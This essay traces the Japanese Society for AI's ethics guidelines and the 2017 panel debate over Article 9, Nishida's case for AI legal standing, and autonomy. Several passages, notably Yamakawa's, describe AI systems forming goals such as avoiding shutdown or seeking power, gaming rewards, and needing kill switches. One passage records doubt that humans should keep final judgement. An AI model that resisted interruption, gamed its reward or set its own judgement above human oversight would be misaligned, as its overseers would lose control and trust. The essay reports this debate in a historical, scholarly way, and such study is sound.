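In May 2017, someone asked what activities would follow from the promise of dialogue in Article 8. One was the AI ELSI Award, which the committee announced in June 2019. It extended the deadline for entries that summer and in November honoured work in two categories, Perspective and Practice. Learned societies usually give prizes for academic work, but JSAI wanted to go beyond this and work with society to share the problems that AI raises (JSAI, 2019). The judges included Ema and Takeda from the committee, as well as a media-art researcher and a consultant on information policy.

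A prize can show others good practice to copy, but it does nothing about bad practice. The committee opened a second round of its prize in 2021 and a third in January 2025. The University of Tokyo's *Project Researcher Kaira Sekiguchi, Professor Yukio Ohsawa and Emeritus Professor Koichi Hori* (2025) reports that the three received a special award on 29 May 2025. One of the recipients, Hori, was an early member of the committee and had helped to write the Guidelines. The committee posted its report on the third round on 29 May 2026.

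The committee also kept holding public sessions. At the 2019 annual conference it asked whether AI research was free, given the worldwide AI ethics movement, and in 2022 it held a session on AI creativity and copyright. On 25 April 2023, about five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, it posted a message on large generative models, the systems that produce text and images on request. This message came from JSAI as a society, unlike the 2016 draft code. The recommendations for the society's fortieth anniversary followed on 13 June 2026. JSAI lists both the message and the recommendations among the committee's notices.

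These activities are evidence against the charge that dialogue was only a slogan for 2017. The committee kept talking in public for nine years and addressed discrimination directly in its work on fairness and diversity. The activities are weaker evidence that the Guidelines changed how anyone does research, because the committee could have given prizes and held symposiums without the Guidelines.

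JSAI has probably never revised the Guidelines. The committee's announcements from August 2018 to January 2020, and from January 2021 to June 2026, include no new version, and Wright was still discussing the 2017 text in 2023. A revision in the months not covered by these announcements is possible but unlikely. Changing the text would not be hard, since under the Japanese version the committee meets when it sees a need and the board approves the result. In the English translation, the committee itself gives that approval.

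## What Nishida argued for, and the committee's view of AI risk

Nishida gave his fullest recorded account of his views on AI ethics at the Ethics Committee's open discussion in May 2017. Readers of English can easily miss it, because JSAI's detailed English report omits the panel session and its English summary gives most panelists' remarks without names. In JSAI's Japanese record, which names the speakers, Nishida defends Article 9, the most unusual of the nine, and says that he pushed for it.

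### A rule for AI itself

Under Article 9, AI can become a member of society, or something close to one, only if it can comply with the Guidelines as JSAI's members do. This condition places no duties on today's programs, and society would not have to admit an AI that met it.

The draft code of June 2016 had no equivalent of Article 9. The committee probably added the article in its December revision, but may have done so later. Matsuo told the 2017 audience that the board had at one point voted the text down and that the committee had then amended it.

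When he announced the Guidelines, Matsuo compared Article 9 to Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, because it extends the researchers' rules to the AI they make. At the panel he called it recursive, because if researchers built a very advanced AI, it would have to follow the Guidelines, and so would any AI it built. Matsuo added that the committee had no existing system in mind.

It is hard to say what compliance would mean for an AI, since the other eight articles are about researchers. A program could protect people's privacy, but Article 8 also asks members to learn from the public and support others who want to improve, which would be difficult for the software in a car. AI would also be held to a stricter standard than JSAI's members, who in the Japanese text only take care to use the Guidelines as a guide.

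Matsuo expected and wanted the article to puzzle many readers. He hoped they would go on to ask what it takes to be a member of society and whether a machine could follow ethical rules at all. He thought Japan was a good place to ask these questions, because its people had grown up with friendly robots in comics such as *Astro Boy* and with a tradition of countless gods. He also mentioned Japan's large number of industrial robots per head, but this is weaker evidence, because people can accept a welding robot in a factory without wanting it as a member of society.

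### Nishida's practical reason

Nishida gave a more practical reason for Article 9. AI was starting to make automatic decisions that affected people's lives, as in self-driving cars, or their property, as in financial trading. People would want to understand such systems and prevent harmful ones from hurting anyone. But the laws and customs that societies have developed for this purpose are designed for dealings between people. Nishida therefore saw value in giving AI a social standing, or one like a corporation's.

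The comparison with a corporation suggests how this might work. A company can legally own property, sign contracts and be sued, so a person it has harmed can claim against it without first finding the employee at fault. If a self-driving car had similar legal standing, an injured pedestrian could claim against a fund held in the car's name without having to prove whether the owner, the manufacturer or a programmer had made the mistake. Nishida did not go into this much detail. One danger of this arrangement is that a manufacturer could put very little in the fund and avoid paying anything more.

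JSAI's English summary makes Nishida's view sound firmer than it was. It attributes to an unnamed panelist the view that AI "needed to be recognized as legal persona". In Japanese, Nishida said only that it would be meaningful to give AI such a status, and he did not specify which rights or duties would come with it.

*Artificial Intelligence and Ethics* (Matsuo, Nishida and colleagues, 2016), which all nine members signed, reports that the committee had also discussed the idea of a new legal category, the "artificial person" (人工人), alongside the natural persons and corporations that the law already recognizes. Matsuo and colleagues noted that the writer Jerry Kaplan had made the same argument, and suggested that such AIs might one day compete on safety as companies compete for profit.

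The nine authors were also thinking of cars. In 2016 the driver was responsible if a partly automated car crashed. They expected that once cars made finer judgements for themselves, manufacturers would become liable in some cases and insurers would need new arrangements. American road-safety regulators had already told Google that they would regard the AI in its self-driving car as the driver. So when Nishida argued for Article 9 in 2017, he used an idea the committee had already discussed.

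### Gal's objections

Danit Gal, the guest from the IEEE, praised the committee for trying to hold researchers and their technology to the same high standard, which she called revolutionary. But she had three doubts about Article 9. She asked how engineers could build humanlike intelligence when people did not yet understand their own. She suspected a double standard, and asked how anyone could hold AI responsible for its decisions when people had made its data and algorithms. She also asked whether society should treat AI as an equal, a servant or a superior.

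The novelist Satoshi Hase defended Article 9 by arguing that the committee had used the human ethical standard because nobody could yet define a higher one. He thought the committee might rewrite the article if AI became more ethical than people, or if research exposed serious errors in human thinking that AI could avoid.

Koichi Hori said that the committee took no position on whether AI was equal, superior or inferior to people, because society as a whole should decide. He read Article 9 as a question about what people ought to consider if someone built an AI capable of joining society. Hori thus answered Gal's third doubt by declining to choose, which was reasonable for a learned society, but his answer fits poorly with the word "must" in the article.

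Hori then asked Gal to explain the double standard. She replied that people expect a machine to be rational, moral and responsible, as a human is, although nobody has built a machine that can bear responsibility. She said that if the committee meant AI to be a member of society, it also had to mean that AI would have duties and responsibilities, and she did not think the committee had considered this.

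Nobody answered her at that point, and the moderator, Katsue Nagakura, turned to a question from the public about research. Hase returned to the subject near the end of the session and argued that an AI would have to communicate well enough to fulfil its responsibilities before it could join society. Hase thought that an AI that could not do this could not have the same rights as people, and that one that could not account for its actions would struggle to qualify.

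This accepts Gal's principle and makes responsibility a requirement for entry, but it leaves open what would happen to an AI that failed in its duties. A fine works on a company because its owners want to keep their money, and it is not obvious what penalty would work on a program. No panelist answered Gal's first doubt, about how engineers could reproduce an intelligence they did not understand.

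### Constraint and conscience

Nagakura asked whether the Guidelines would constrain research. Matsuo said that of course they would not, since JSAI was a free place. But he thought society needed to discuss what researchers should and should not do, and he hoped that following the Guidelines would help their work have a good influence. Hideaki Takeda pointed to the softened verbs and asked the audience to think of the Guidelines as a constraint in a positive sense, not as regulation.

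Nishida was less willing to drop the word. He distinguished constraints imposed by an institution from constraints in a person's own mind. He explained that the Guidelines came partly from a feeling that researchers should not work with only papers or business in mind. He did not expect them to lead directly to regulation, but he thought it would be wrong for them to involve no constraint at all.

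His distinction is the panel's best explanation of how an unenforced text could still matter. A researcher who has agreed to think about harm may drop a project that no committee would have stopped. But this depends entirely on the researcher. Nishida had in mind someone who cares only about papers, and that person is the least likely to feel such a constraint.

The panel tested this when Gal asked whether engineers should build something merely because they could. She had just told Makoto Shiono that autonomous weapons already existed, and that she had worked on some during her military service in Israel. Hiromitsu Hattori, Takeda and another panelist, Satoshi Kurihara, all said, more or less, that engineers would build whatever was technically possible.

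Takeda admitted that the usual justification was probably an excuse, because engineers could not know whether their work would improve anything. Takeda suggested that the next generation of AI research might need researchers to identify and assess the possible harms of what they made. Hori would never do military research but thought any technology could have military uses, even a shogi program. Hori thought JSAI could ask researchers to imagine misuse as fully as they could and try to prevent it.

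### Nishida's bet on autonomous AI

Hiroshi Yamakawa, who headed a non-profit developing general-purpose AI modelled on the whole brain, gave the most technical account of the danger. Yamakawa compared autonomous AI to an employee who thinks independently. Such an employee is more useful than one who waits for instructions, but may do things the boss didn't ask for.

Yamakawa traced the problem to reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns from rewards. A program can develop secondary goals from the main goal people gave it, much as a child who learns that money is useful for getting other things may come to want money for its own sake. Some of these secondary goals may be dangerous. Yamakawa proposed several levels of "kill switch", along with ways to detect dangerous goals and research on stopping them from forming. This raised Article 9 again, and the problem of giving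 AI something like human ethics. Yamakawa thought halting AI development was almost impossible, because it was profitable and the profits paid for further development.

Kurihara said that AI was still a tool and that the real test would come when machines began to find their own purposes. Nishida objected that it was too simple to equate autonomy with evil, and dangerous to call AI a tool. AI might be only a tool in the short term, he said, but in the long term it would become more like a partner. He thought people using AI as a tool might do something unethical, and he wanted to bet on the possibility that people working with autonomous AI would do better.

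A tool does what its user wants, so it gives a dishonest user more power and no reason to stop. An autonomous partner might refuse a manager's order to hide a safety fault, for example, or explain why hiding it was wrong. But Nishida's bet succeeds only if the AI has good values, and Yamakawa had just described how an autonomous system could acquire bad ones. Nishida did not answer that argument, though he acknowledged uncertainty by calling his view a bet.

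Gal asked whether people would give such a partner freedom of expression and freedom to make decisions. Nishida supported freedom of expression, saying it was important for AI to be able to say what it wanted to because it might have something better to say than people did. He was unsure whether human beings would keep the final judgement on decisions. JSAI's English summary attributes the support for free expression to "the panelists", but in the Japanese record only Nishida expresses it.

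### What the committee feared in 2016

The September 2016 article had shown much less interest in autonomous AI. It divided the subject into four themes: the risks of AI itself and people's feelings about them, the ethics of the people who develop or use AI, its effects on jobs and education, and its consequences for law and society. Because nine people wrote the article jointly, its judgements cannot safely be treated as Nishida's own.

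They first addressed the fear, raised in books by Ray Kurzweil and Nick Bostrom, that an AI could improve itself until it escaped human control. They replied that nobody had a workable way to build an AI that could improve itself. They admitted that they could not prove such a danger impossible, but it felt unreal to them at that stage of the technology. Almost all the experts on the committee doubted that AI itself posed a risk.

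For support they cited well-known researchers who were tired of the subject. Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese company Baidu, had compared worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, two leaders of deep learning, had said in 2015 that people were confusing intelligence with human traits produced by evolution, such as the desire to survive or dominate others, which machines would not have. Yamakawa's argument the following year is a good reply, because a program could learn to seek power or avoid being switched off as a means to some other goal, without any evolved desire.

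The authors did take some risks from AI itself seriously. They were persuaded by research at Google on unintended harm, which described several ways a system could go wrong:

- Its designers might give it the wrong objective, so that it causes damage on the side or finds a cheap way to earn its reward.
- Checking its behaviour might cost so much that it has to guess from a few examples.
- It might experiment recklessly while learning, or judge badly in situations missing from its training data.

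They also approved of work on an "emergency stop button", a way of training a system so that it does not learn to avoid being interrupted. So they doubted runaway self-improvement but accepted that ordinary systems could be dangerous by accident.

They thought the people using AI were a more realistic and more immediate danger. In July 2016, police in Dallas had killed a gunman with a bomb carried by a remote-controlled robot. They conceded that the robot was hardly AI, but used the case to argue that countries needed to discuss military uses of AI soon. They suggested that Japan might become known for using AI only for peace.

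They also warned about emotional manipulation, which they thought got too little attention. People readily become attached to anything that seems to converse with them, and some owners of Sony's robot dog AIBO had held funerals for it. As conversational programs improved, someone could use them to make people buy things, commit crimes or fall in love. They described a Chinese man who had fallen in love with the chatbot Xiaoice and could not stop using it. They asked whether a company that knew exactly how to present a product to make a particular person buy it should be allowed to do so. Nishida's own research, on how machines can read and sustain people's interest in a conversation, was closely related, but the article does not attribute the warning to him.

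The authors expected particular tasks to disappear more often than whole occupations. Ticket gates, for example, had changed the work of Japanese station staff without abolishing it. They also asked who would own works made by AI, and whether people might need a legal right to have small offences overlooked once cameras could detect every one. They believed the answers to all such questions depended on what kind of society people wanted, and hoped that AI might help build a fairer and more sustainable one, though they wondered whether this was too optimistic.

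### How the technical judgements have aged

The authors' doubts about self-improving AI reflect the technology of 2016, when they did not know how to build AI that helps make better AI. Such AI is now in use. It writes most of the leading laboratories' code and does a growing share of their research, so Matsuo's recursive reading of Article 9 is more practical than it was in 2017.

Bengio has also changed his mind and now warns of the danger. In March 2023 he signed *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute that asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months.

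Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it to train them. Like Article 9, the constitution applies ethical standards to the AI itself. But Anthropic wrote it for the AI, whereas JSAI wanted AI to follow rules written for researchers. For now, Anthropic also generally puts human oversight ahead of the model's own ethical judgement, because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. This is more cautious than Nishida's support for AI autonomy, though he too had left open who should make the final decision.

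### From legal standing to tact

In *Societal Aspects of Artificial Intelligence*, a short survey of AI's ethical, legal and social issues, Nishida (2018) argued that the AI boom that began around 2011 differed from earlier ones because it involved society so broadly. He covered ethical principles for using AI as well as for research and development, whereas the Guidelines had dealt mainly with researchers.

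In 2020 Nishida published a more philosophical paper, *Harmonizing Artificial Intelligence for Social Good*, with Nicolas Berberich and Shoko Suzuki. They argued that debate on AI ethics needed ideas from outside the West, including from China and Japan, and proposed harmony as one of them. After comparing its meanings in music, society and other fields, they concluded that harmony is essentially about well-balanced relationships and appropriate actions.

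They used the German word *Takt* (tact) for the ability that makes such relationships possible. A tactful person judges what a situation calls for and keeps things in proportion. The three authors wanted engineers to give AI something like this ability, and wanted people to design and use AI tactfully. A tactful system would have to be sensitive to its social setting and roughly infer what the people around it were thinking and feeling. For example, a household assistant might notice that its owner had just received bad news and hold back a cheerful reminder.

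This approach avoids some of the trouble with Article 9, because nobody has to decide whether an assistant is a member of society before asking it to behave considerately. It also fits Nishida's long-running work on gaze, nodding and attention, though the paper has several authors and its ideas may be as much Berberich's or Suzuki's as his.

Tact can conflict with the free expression that Nishida wanted for AI in 2017, because being tactful sometimes means holding back an honest opinion. A machine that can tell when its owner is grieving could also use that ability to sell something, which is the kind of manipulation that he and the rest of the committee warned about in 2016.
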